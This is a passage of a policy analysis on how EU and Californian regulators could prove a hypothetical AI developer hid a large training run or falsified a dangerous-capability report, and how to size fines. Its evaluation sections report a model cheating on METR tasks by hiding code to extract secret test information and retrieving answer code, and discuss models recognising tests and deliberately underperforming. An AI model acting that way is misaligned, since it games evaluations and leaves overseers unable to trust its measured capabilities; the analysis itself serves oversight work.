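The second estimate, 6 × parameters × training tokens, does not depend on utilisation. Investigators can count the parameters in the model file and work out the tokens from the training settings. Developers train a model in steps, with a fixed number of tokens in each, so the total is the number of steps multiplied by the tokens per step. For example, *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) reports training a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters for 18,000 steps of 491,520 tokens. That is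 about 8.8 billion tokens and 6.6×10^18 FLOP, roughly a thirty-millionth of Company A's run. If Company A's model had a trillion parameters and its logs showed 33 trillion tokens, the formula would give 2×10^26 FLOP, the same as the estimate from the chips.

Investigators using the formula can overestimate a training run's compute if they count the wrong parameters. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, and the calculation should include only those. If Company A's trillion-parameter model used 100 billion parameters per token, training it on 33 trillion tokens would take 2×10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold but far below the Californian one.

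The two estimates can also differ because training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and recalculates them later. If it repeats the whole forward pass, the chips perform eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, a third more. Investigators should check whether the software did this before they treat a gap between the estimates as a sign of dishonesty.

If the estimates agree and come from different sources, such as a cloud provider's bills and the developer's own training settings, Company A will have little left to dispute. If the company denies the run altogether, investigators can use a method that Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. It compares the chip-hours that a company used with those that its declared work would need:

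chip-hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × utilisation)

Suppose Company A claimed that it had used its cluster only to train a model of 8×10^24 FLOP, just below the European threshold. At 40 per cent utilisation, this would account for 5.6 million of the cluster's 139 million chip-hours. The company could reply that the remaining chip-hours went to running experiments or serving customers, but it would then need records of that work too.

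### Counting the work after the main run

Whether a developer near a threshold must give notice can depend on what the law counts as training. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The main run alone uses 9×10^24 FLOP, just short of the European threshold. The developer then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. Generating text needs only the forward pass (two operations per parameter and token), so 5 trillion tokens of attempts add 10^24 FLOP. Training on 1 trillion of those tokens adds another 6×10^23 FLOP. This brings the total to 1.06×10^25 FLOP, so the developer owes a notice.

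The Commission also counts the compute used to generate synthetic training text, including text that is later discarded, so investigators need logs from the machines that generated it and from the main training cluster. In California, a developer near SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations could argue that this compute does not count, because the law does not mention synthetic data generation.

### Making training records harder to falsify

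All of these methods depend on records that a developer could lose or alter, so researchers have been looking for ways to make training leave more reliable evidence.

Shavit proposed in 2023 that AI chips record their own work. At random moments, software built into each chip would copy the piece of the model in its memory and store a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the original. The developer would keep a "training transcript" containing the data, the settings and saved versions of the model. Inspectors would use a directory of chip owners to choose chips at random, then check that the training described in the transcript produces pieces of the model that match those chips' hashes.

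Random checks work well on a large run because so many chips take part. Suppose Company A owned 100,000 chips, used half of them for the run and had each of those save a piece every ten days on average, the rate Shavit assumes. Over 30 days, a chip in the run would have a 95 per cent chance of saving at least one piece. A chip chosen at random from all 100,000 would then have a 47.5 per cent chance of holding evidence. The chance of finding nothing on four such chips would be 0.525^4, or less than 8 per cent. Shavit presented the scheme as a high-level design with unsolved problems, and many chips already in use lacked the security features it needed.

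Choi and colleagues, who include Shavit, developed tests for checking the transcript. They found that a model temporarily predicts the text it has just trained on better than other text. A verifier can therefore test whether a saved version of the model shows this advantage on the text that the developer claims to have used just before saving it. In doubtful cases, the verifier repeats a short stretch of the training and compares the results. The tests caught simulated transcripts that joined two different runs or listed data that the model was not trained on. They worked on models of up to 1 billion parameters but do not cover reinforcement learning, because the developer cannot know the training data in advance.

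The new tests add about 1.3 per cent to the computation of the original run. For Company A, even this small share would take all 50,000 chips about 36 hours. An authority would need access to a very large cluster, or would have to check a smaller sample.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, object that a model can memorize all the declared data and still have trained on more. This is a serious weakness when an authority wants to know how large a run was, although Choi and colleagues could find some added data by repeating parts of the training. Liu and Sharma's system stores fingerprints of the model and the data in a signed chain at each step of training, and occasionally repeats a step to check the record.

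Liu and Sharma tested their system on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. On a model of about 2 billion, training took up to 19 per cent longer. If the same were true at Company A's scale, which nobody has shown, the run would have lasted up to 22 more days. Few developers would accept that voluntarily. The system was built to help scientists trust one another's results, and it would need much more testing before a regulator could rely on it to fine a company.

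Other recent work addresses parts of the problem. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a signed record of a run's data, code, settings, chip type, and start and end times, but an investigator would still have to establish how many chips were used and at what utilisation. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a working prototype that signs training records automatically, but so far it handles only simple models that classify or predict from tables and images. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that stores hashes during fine-tuning so that a customer can later check any part of the work they choose.

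These tools verify the runs a developer has declared but cannot show that it has no others. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that enters and leaves a cluster. This could expose undeclared work on known machines, but the paper explicitly excludes undeclared clusters.

Baker and colleagues address this problem with six layers of checks. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that record traffic between chips, and sensors that measure signals such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. The technical layers still need substantial research and testing, while whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with little preparation. The scheme is meant for governments that distrust one another, so a regulator with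 legal power over a company may need less of it.

The most direct way to prove a training run's size would be to use chips that count their own operations. H100s already contain performance counters, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and their readings would not be reliable evidence against a determined company. Ansari cites an estimate that secure counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, which would be far too late to help with Company A.

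Better use of existing records could come much sooner. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers report each customer's total computation to the US export-control agency or to accredited auditors twice a year, supported by billing and utilisation records. Providers would also have to share information, because a customer may use several of them. Lawmakers could adapt this to training runs and require developers with their own data centres to keep the same records. It would make sense to keep the records for ten years, the Commission's outer limit for fines. A summary of chip-hours and utilisation for each large job would take up very little space, and with one, investigators could have established the size of Company A's run in an afternoon.

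## Proving that a capability or safety report was false

Company A's February report claimed that its model had scored low enough to pass a dangerous-capability test, but the company's internal results recorded a failure. An enforcer needs more than these two documents, because test scores vary with the software around the model, the scoring rules and luck. Company A can therefore say that it had two defensible results and published one of them. The enforcer has to rule out that explanation and then show what the company knew.

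### Telling an honest error from a lie

| What went wrong | Example | Evidence that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | A bug in the scoring program counts successful attacks as failures, and staff believe the low score. | Raw logs that reveal the bug, and messages showing that nobody knew of it before publication |
| Selective reporting | Staff run the test ten times and publish the only pass. | Dated logs of every run, and drafts that mention the other nine |
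| False result | Staff record a failure and publish a pass. | The internal result, dated before publication, and proof that the authors had seen it |
| Invented test | The report describes a test that nobody ran. | No computing job, output files or invoice for the test, and staff who cannot describe it |

Raw logs are the best place to start. For each task, they normally contain the instructions, the model's answers and actions, and the grade. Thousands of consistent transcripts are harder to fake than a total in a spreadsheet. Investigators can also regrade the transcripts, which would expose a scoring bug even if the model no longer existed.

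Selective reporting is harder to spot because the published score is real. Suppose a model succeeds at 55 per cent of hacking tasks in the long run, and the developer treats 50 per cent as dangerous. On a test of 100 tasks, the model still has about a 13 per cent chance of scoring below 50 through luck. If staff run the test ten times, the chance of at least one pass is:

1 − 0.87^10 ≈ 0.75

A developer that keeps rerunning a test will therefore probably get the result it wants. SB 53 bans misleading statements as well as false ones, so publishing only the lucky run could still break the law.

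Drafts and dates help to show why a result changed. If a draft from mid-January reports a failure and the final version reports a pass, there should be some record of what happened in between, such as a bug fix and a new run. An honest error can also become deception if the company discovers the bug and leaves the claim online. The defence contractor MORSECORP ran into this problem when it was slow to correct its cybersecurity score.

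Internal messages can be ambiguous evidence. In 2016 Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX, told a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)" about the aircraft's flight-control software. Two of the aircraft later crashed, killing 346 people, and prosecutors charged Forkner with fraud. A jury acquitted him in 2022. His message suggested that he had given the regulator wrong information, but not that he had known it was wrong at the time. An enforcer should check whether each message was written before or after the statement to the regulator, and what its writer had seen when the statement was made.

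The Commission may be able to read more of these messages than California can. In *Akzo Nobel* (2010), a competition case, the EU's Court of Justice refused to treat a company's exchanges with its in-house lawyers as confidential. The Commission would probably rely on the same rule under the AI Act. California protects such exchanges unless the company sought the lawyer's help to commit a crime or fraud.

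A test that never happened leaves no records, but missing logs prove little if the company routinely deletes logs after a month. Investigators should also look for other traces a real test would have left, such as a computing bill, a payment to outside testers or a meeting about the results. If none of these exists and nobody can say who ran the test, the company will struggle to defend its claim.

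### How one model can get several honest scores

In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published three very different estimates of what OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could do (METR, 2026). METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. Length here means the time a skilled person would need, which may be quite different from how long the model runs (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

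METR's method fits a curve of this form to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, and β describes how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the value of t at which p is one half.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. On one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about the secret tests. On another, it retrieved source code that described the expected answer. METR had to decide how to score these attempts.

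| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR trusts its test |

Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the middle estimate is so uncertain. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. A developer that published only "11.3 hours" would have followed the usual rule and would not have lied, but readers would not have known that the figure depended on a scoring decision.

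That decision matters even more in a test of hacking. A model that breaks into the files containing the answers has cheated, but it has also shown that it can hack. Counting the attempt as a failure would make the model look safer because it used the skill the test was meant to detect.

The software around a model, called a harness, can make a similar difference. It controls which tools the model can use and what the model remembers between steps. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal. Scores depend partly on how many actions the model takes. Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that used OpenAI's own memory features.

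With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other harness preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. With this second harness, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even when the testers set its reasoning effort to "none", far above its best result with the standard harness.

OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". The score is genuine, and any developer can use the features behind it, but the comparison that spread in the press was misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's coverage had compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The fair comparison was Astra's 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%.

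Developers want high scores on puzzles but low scores on tests for dangerous skills, so in a safety report they are tempted to understate what a model can do. A developer that tested hacking only with a basic harness could honestly record a low score, even if customers with better software got much more out of the model. An investigator should ask whether the test gave the model at least the tools that customers would have.

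Companies can also change published figures without explanation. TNW reports that Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post and found five altered results. Astra's hallucination rate, a measure of how often it makes things up, went from 4.2 per cent to 2 per cent and back within days. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the version, harness and run. That may be true, but a change of about two points halved this rate. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told Fortune that scores often shift just before a launch, and suggested that companies state what changed when they revise a score. Such a record would help an enforcer tell whether a correction had a technical reason.

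To let readers judge a result, a truthful report would have to disclose:

- which version of the model the developer tested, and whether customers get the same one;
- the harness, tools, reasoning effort and number of attempts;
- the number of tasks and the margin of error;
- how often the model cheated and how the testers scored it;
- any other runs that gave a different answer;
- the level that counted as dangerous, and when the developer chose it.

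Large developers do not always meet this standard. TNW reports that two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, found that Astra's system card did not give the number of items in the hallucination test. SB 53 requires only summaries of risk assessments and their results, so leaving out one of these details is not automatically a violation. It is a violation if the missing detail would have reversed the conclusion, because the summary is then misleading.

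### When the model recognises the test

A developer can follow every step correctly and still publish a wrong result if the model behaves differently when tested than in real use. Researchers call a model's ability to tell the two apart "evaluation awareness". In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts of tests and of real conversations and asked which were which. They measured the chance that a model would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, where guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did better than their predecessors.

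A model that recognises a test might deliberately underperform, so a dangerous model can look weak. It might also behave well because it expects to be watched, or badly because it expects no real consequences. A published score can therefore be too reassuring or too alarming even if no one at the company lied.

This gives developers a plausible defence, but they need evidence that the model acted differently because it recognised the test, not just that it recognised it. Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognise tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues in which models' behaviour changed little when the models said they were being tested. It also cites a finding by Nayan and colleagues that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

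An investigator could try to check the defence by altering the internal signals of Company A's model while it runs. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its signals so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. If a similar adjustment sharply raised the hacking score of Company A's model, the defence would become more credible, although the adjustment might also have affected the model in other ways.

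What the developer knew before it published matters more for a penalty. Its logs can help show this, because some models write in their reasoning that they think they are being tested. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic reported that the rate of such remarks rose from 20 to 80 per cent as it trained Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model because it mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable. A developer whose logs are full of such remarks should disclose them with the score. Their absence is weaker evidence, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

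Volkswagen could not have used this defence for its diesel cars, because its own engineers had programmed them to recognise emissions tests. An AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. If Company A had recorded a pass and published it, evaluation awareness might have explained why the pass was wrong. But Company A recorded a failure and published a pass, and evaluation awareness does not explain that change.

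### Testing the model again

The Commission can test the model itself if a developer's answers are insufficient. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may also test a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The AI Office would have a good reason to test the model after an answer like Company A's, which the employee's evidence contradicts.

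Before requesting access, the AI Office may choose to hold a "structured dialogue" about the company's internal testing. This could clear up an innocent mistake quickly, but it would also warn a dishonest company. If the AI Office fears that someone might delete the logs, it should demand them before starting a dialogue.

Article 2 of the European Commission's July 2026 regulation on these procedures lets the Commission request access to the model's weights (the parameters that training adjusts), its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission can also ask to inspect and change the system's state while the model runs, which would permit experiments like Hua's. It may demand all the access that the company's employees have, and the company must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. A filter that blocks hacking requests would probably count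 as such a limit if the evaluation is meant to test what the model can do without the filter.

The Commission may also make the company disable logging of the evaluation, as far as needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. Otherwise, Company A could read the test questions as they arrived and adjust the model before the evaluation was over. But without logs, the company would have no record of its own with which to challenge the result. The Commission should therefore keep a complete log and let the company's experts examine it before imposing any fine.

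Finding independent testers may be difficult. When the Commission appoints an outside expert, it has to consider shared ownership, management and staff, and any contracts with AI developers during at least the previous 12 months. The most experienced organisations often work with developers. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information. METR says it did not change any conclusions after OpenAI's review, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The regulation does not automatically exclude an organisation with such ties to developers, though Company A would certainly raise them.

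SB 53 gives California no equivalent power, so the attorney general would need a court's help sooner than the Commission would. Once he sues, the state's rules on evidence let him demand to inspect and test electronic material held by the other side, and a judge can enforce the demand.

A new test can rule out chance as the explanation for a low published score. Suppose Company A published a score of 30 out of 100 and the Commission's test gives a success rate of about 55 per cent. A model with that success rate would score 30 or less by chance in fewer than one test in a million. But the Commission's result may be higher because it used a better harness or gave the model more time. It should therefore repeat the original test with the original settings before trying anything stronger. If the first repeat reproduces the failing score in Company A's internal files, the company can hardly attribute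 that score to chance.

### Whether the tested version still exists

Any new test will come at least ten months after the original. By then, customers may be using a different version of the model from the one Company A's staff tested. Extra safety training could lower the hacking score, while new tools could raise it. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 expressly requires a developer to keep the exact version it tested. According to the text in AGORA's archive, SB 53's five-year retention rule covers only what developers redact from published documents, not raw logs or old copies of the model.

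Investigators should ask for the saved version of the model identified in the test logs and compare its digital fingerprint with any recorded at the time. They also need the original tasks, instructions and tools. If another AI model graded the answers, they need that model too, since a replacement could grade more strictly. If only a later version of Company A's model survives, a new test shows what that version can do but is much weaker evidence about the February report, so the old transcripts become the main evidence.

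The model version can also matter when a company tests one model and releases another. Critics accused Meta of doing this in 2025, saying its published Llama 4 results came from an internal version. The score in such a case may be real, but the developer misled readers if it presented it as the public model's.

### What the company must have known

EU law requires the Commission to show that a developer acted "intentionally or negligently". The Court of Justice interpreted the same words in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), a case about a German housing company that had kept tenants' personal data for too long. It held that a company can be at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was an infringement, even if it did not realise that it was breaking the law. The authority did not have to prove that managers took part in the infringement or knew about it. If a court read the AI Act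 in the same way, Company A could not avoid a penalty by showing that its executives never saw the test results.

SB 53's ban on false statements does not mention intent or negligence. The ban covers only "materially" false or misleading statements, and the law does not define "materially". A judge would probably ask whether the error could have mattered to someone relying on the report, such as a customer or a safety official. Publishing 31 per cent instead of 32 would rarely matter unless the difference moved the model across a threshold.

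SB 53's exception protects a developer only if its statement was both reasonable and made in good faith. An employee who sincerely believes that a model is safe without having looked at the test results acts in good faith but not reasonably. An employee who cites a respectable test while knowing that a better one gave the opposite answer may not be acting in good faith. California courts usually expect whoever claims an exemption from a statute to prove that it applies, so Company A would have to explain how it reached its conclusion. To do that, it would need the same logs and messages that the state is looking for.

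Lawmakers added the exception to meet opponents' objections, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Its purpose is sensible, since developers might stop publishing uncertain results if every mistake led to a penalty. But the legislature also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Without an auditor's record, the state relies more on the developer's own account of what seemed reasonable at the time.

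Phrasing a claim as an opinion does not always protect a company. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about statements to investors, the US Supreme Court held that an honest opinion can still mislead if it leaves out important facts about its basis. The Court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. A court could reason similarly about a developer that writes "we believe the model is safe" after skipping the relevant test.

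### Company A's internal failure and public pass

Company A's best excuse would be that the failing run was invalid. It might say that the model had cheated, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, and that staff removed those attempts before calculating the final score. Removing them could have been an honest decision. The enforcer should ask who made it, whether the rule for removing attempts existed before the test, and whether staff also applied it to runs that passed. If someone wrote the rule only after seeing the failure, and the report never mentioned it, the good-faith exception should not apply.

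The company might instead produce a second run that the model passed. The case then concerns selective reporting, and the outcome depends on why staff chose to report that run. Fixing a bug would be a good reason, but a weaker harness or a lucky result would not, particularly if the company's safety framework said that any failure counted. If there is no second run and no record of a correction, California can treat the result in the February report as false. The error is clearly material, because it changed a fail to a pass under the company's own threshold.

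The people who wrote the report may never have seen the failure, perhaps because the testing team sent its results to a manager who told the writers that everything was fine. That would help the writers personally, but a company that publishes a safety result without checking it against the test file has not acted reasonably. The excuse is weaker still for the April compliance statement, because the company had two more months to check and was vouching for its own procedures.

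The September answer requires the least proof of anyone's state of mind, because negligence is enough and the correct result was in the company's own files. The Commission would need to prove deliberate deception only if it wanted to treat the breach as intentional.

Before it decides, the Commission can ask Company A to list every run of the test, with the date, model version, settings and score. In *Orkem* (1989), the Court of Justice held that the Commission may compel a company to supply facts and documents but not to admit an infringement. A list of test runs consists of facts, so Company A would have to provide it. The company will have at least 21 days to prepare any written defence to the Commission's preliminary findings, which must also be correct, complete and not misleading.

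## Setting the fine and rewarding those who come forward

Once an enforcer has proved that Company A lied, it should set a fine large enough that a company would expect to lose more than it gains from concealment, even allowing for the chance that nobody finds out. For a company with a turnover of 20 billion, no maximum fine in force is high enough unless discovery is very likely. Enforcers can make discovery more likely by reducing fines for companies that confess and by paying employees who report what they know.

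### How large the fine would have to be

The standard method comes from the economist Gary Becker. In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), he assumed that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than they lose. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell later developed the idea into a general theory of fines. A company that cares only about money has no reason to conceal anything if:

p × F ≥ g

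Here p is the chance that the company will have to pay, F is the fine and g is the gain from concealment.

Suppose concealment was worth 500 million to Company A, because it could sell the model months before its staff would have fixed the danger. Suppose also that its chance of paying a fine was 20 per cent. The fine would have to be at least:

500 million ÷ 0.2 = 2.5 billion

That is 12.5 per cent of the company's turnover. A fine of only 500 million would leave concealment profitable, because the company would break even in the one case in five when it was fined and keep the whole gain in the other four.

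Both inputs are invented, but a 20 per cent chance of paying is not unusually low. Bryant and Eckard estimated in *Price Fixing* (1991) that a price-fixing conspiracy in the United States had at most a 13 to 17 per cent chance of being prosecuted in any one year. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds are detected. An authority also has to win its case, so if 40 per cent of hidden test failures are detected and the Commission proves half of those, the company's chance of paying is 20 per cent.

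The gain from lying may be easier to establish than the odds of being caught, because companies forecast the gain themselves. A presentation estimating the sales Company A would lose from a three-month delay would be good evidence, and investigators may find it in the same files as proof of the lie.

Polinsky and Shavell usually base the fine on the harm instead of the gain, so that companies remain free to do things that benefit society more than they hurt it. That makes sense for pollution from a useful factory, but a false safety report has no comparable benefit, and its harm is hard to price if the model has not yet hurt anyone. The gain is therefore the better basis here. If a court ordered Company A to give up the 500 million, an additional fine of 2 billion would be enough.

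### Comparing the legal maximums

The EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent of turnover is 600 million for Company A. That fine deters the company from taking a gain of 500 million only if its chance of paying is at least 83 per cent (500 ÷ 600).

Delay weakens the threat further. If Company A discounts future money at 8 per cent a year, a fine of 600 million that arrives five years after the lie is equivalent to only about 408 million on the day it lies, so the fine would not deter it even if it were certain. Growth in turnover could raise the maximum fine, however. In cartel cases, the Commission measures turnover in the year before its decision, not the year of the offence. If courts read the AI Act the same way and Company A's turnover had doubled by then, the maximum would be 1.2 billion.

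The next table compares the EU's limit with California's and with several American bills. The bills set daily rates, so their figures are for one violation that lasts a year.

| Law or bill | Maximum | Amount for Company A | Chance of paying needed to deter a gain of 500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of yearly turnover | 600 million | 83% |
| SB 53 (California) | $1 million per violation | $2 million for two false statements | Even certainty is not enough |
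| Schatz-Warner bill (US Congress) | $250,000 per violation per day | $91 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (US Congress, bill) | $2 million per violation per day | $730 million | 68% |
| RAISE Act 2.0 (New York, bill), first violation | $1 million per day | $365 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| RAISE Act 2.0, later violations | $3 million per day | $1.1 billion | 46% |

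Only the first two are in force, and none of the bills could apply to what Company A has already done.

California's legislature chose a low limit deliberately. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the cut from $10 million to $1 million among changes made "to address opposition concerns". The changes also raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. Two business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed the bill, while Anthropic supported it. For a developer as large as Company A, the cut matters less than its size suggests. At a 20 per cent chance of paying, a $2 million penalty deters only a company that expects to gain less than $400,000. The original maximum would have raised that figure to $4 million.

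Senator Mark Warner, joined by fellow Democrats Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, introduced the Schatz-Warner bill, formally the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The bill would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set binding standards, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). Whether a hidden run or a false test result broke the law would therefore depend largely on standards that do not yet exist. The senators introduced the bill on 24 September 2026, and the Senate had scheduled no committee vote when Mills wrote two weeks later. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

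Two other federal bills set a minimum fine instead of a maximum. Warner's earlier proposal would require developers to register their largest models and give the National Security Agency access before release. The fine for failing to comply would be at least $100,000 for each day the model stays available (PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*). A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to submit models for government evaluation, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes that as high enough to stop even the largest companies from treating fines as a business cost. That is doubtful for Company A, which takes in about $55 million a day. The bill's ban on releasing a model without complying would probably be a stronger deterrent.

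New York lawmakers are considering a tougher version of the RAISE Act before the original has taken effect. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* reports that the new bill would cover any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years. That would include a well-funded company with almost no revenue, which SB 53's penalty clause misses. The bill would require a senior officer to certify the company's filings. According to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), it would add independent audits by state-licensed auditors and could limit the computing power that AI companies use.

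Audits may do more for deterrence than the higher rates. Doubling Company A's chance of paying from 20 to 40 per cent would halve the fine needed, from 2.5 billion to 1.25 billion. Extra investigators should have a similar effect. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) notes that New York's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026.

### How the count changes the total

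If the state also charged Company A for the defective transparency report, the September answer and any breach of its framework, the maximum fine under SB 53 would rise from $2 million to $5 million. The actual fine could be lower, because the penalty clause, as reproduced on Public.Law, requires the amount to depend on the severity of each violation. SB 53 sets no daily rate, so the state would have trouble fining the company for each day the report stayed online.

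Where a law does set a daily rate, the size of the fine depends largely on when the violation ends. Company A's false report was online for 303 days, from 1 February to 30 November 2026. At the rate in the Schatz-Warner bill, the fine could be up to about $76 million if the violation continued until the company corrected the report. If the violation was the act of publishing it, the maximum would be $250,000. Lawmakers who choose daily fines should therefore state in the law when a violation involving a false statement ends.

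Daily rates suit concealment in one respect, because the fine grows the longer the concealment lasts. The EU's maximum fine is the same whether the concealment lasts one day or three years. The European Commission's text of Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" once, in the sentence on how to choose an amount, but sets no daily rate.

Under California's Unfair Competition Law, small penalties can add up to a large sum when a court counts many violations. The state sued Johnson & Johnson over marketing that hid the dangers of its pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge counted about 275,000 violations, many of them individual brochures and other marketing materials, and imposed a penalty of $1,250 for each, half the maximum. In 2022 an appeals court removed some of the violations but upheld penalties of $302 million. If California could show that Company A had sent its false report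 to 200,000 customers in the state, the maximum penalty of $2,500 each would total $500 million, as much as the company gained. The total would be much smaller if the report had sat unread on a website.

The EU's AI Act does not say whether the 3 per cent limit applies to each infringement separately or to everything the Commission finds in one case. In the Marine Harvest merger case, the Commission imposed fines of €10 million each for failing to give notice of the purchase and for making it too early, and the Court of Justice upheld both. If the same approach applied here, Company A could owe up to 600 million each for its misleading answer and for leaving the danger unreduced. The company would object that its lie only covered up the danger, and a court would have to decide whether these were separate wrongs.

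### Choosing the amount under the AI Act

Article 101 requires the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of an infringement, keep the fine proportionate, and take account of commitments the company has made during the proceedings or under a code of practice. It does not list confessing as a factor. The rules for companies that make or use AI systems also count cooperation with the authorities, previous infringements and the company's financial capacity, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #11* explains. Freshfields thinks fines on developers of general-purpose models will be harder to predict because the criteria for them are less detailed.

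The AI Act punishes misleading answers more severely when they come from developers of general-purpose AI models. A company that misleads a national authority about an AI system can be fined up to 1 per cent of turnover or €7.5 million, whichever is higher. A general-purpose model developer that misleads the Commission can be fined up to 3 per cent, the same limit as for breaking a safety duty. The higher limit is sensible because the Commission depends heavily on developers' own answers.

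Company A's September answer is therefore a serious infringement by its nature. Its gravity depends on what the failed test measured and whether anyone at the company knew the answer was false. Duration counts in the company's favour. If the Commission leaves out the months before its fining power began, the continuing safety and documentation breaches had lasted only about four months by December 2026.

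Deterrence is a reason to impose the full 600 million, because even that is less than a quarter of what the formula requires. But if every concealment draws the maximum fine, a company that has already hidden one thing has no financial reason to tell the truth about the next. The economist George Stigler called the extra penalty for a worse offence "marginal deterrence". If Company A had expected to pay 600 million for its original breaches alone, it could have lied to the Commission in September at no extra cost.

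A fine of about 400 million would be defensible if the Commission proves that the September answer was deliberate. It would leave room for a harsher fine on a developer that hid a danger that injured people. If the Commission can prove only carelessness, 100 million would be more reasonable.

### Reasons to keep fines down

A very large fine also frightens honest companies. Suppose an authority wrongly fines 2 per cent of developers that reported their tests honestly. The formula then has to compare the risks of lying and telling the truth. If e is the chance of a mistaken fine, the condition becomes:

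(p − e) × F ≥ g

For Company A, the fine would need to rise from 2.5 billion to about 2.8 billion (500 million ÷ 0.18). An honest developer would then face an expected loss of about 56 million each time it published a report. It might respond by publishing only what the law requires, in the vaguest terms it can. Reducing mistaken fines is better than raising the fine, and SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith helps to reduce them. The AI Act's fines also cover negligence, so the Commission will have to distinguish ordinary testing errors from carelessness.

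Larger fines also give companies a reason to spend more on hiding violations. A company facing a fine of 2.5 billion would spend up to 125 million to reduce its chance of being fined by five percentage points. If the fine were 600 million, it would spend up to 30 million. Some of that money would go to legitimate legal advice, but some could go to deleting logs early or keeping test results out of writing. Rules that require developers to keep raw results therefore become more important as fines rise.

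For small developers, the EU's maximum fine can be a large share of revenue. The maximum is €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher, so it is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. For a start-up that takes in €30 million a year, that is half its annual revenue. The Commission has to keep the fine proportionate, so it should rarely impose the maximum for a late notice.

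A company's assets also limit how much a legislature can deter it with fines. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell pointed out that a company ignores any part of a penalty that exceeds what it owns, because it cannot pay that part. If a developer has assets of 200 million and a 20 per cent chance of having to pay, its expected loss cannot exceed 40 million, whether the fine is 200 million or 2 billion. It will conceal a problem if it expects to gain more than 40 million by doing so.

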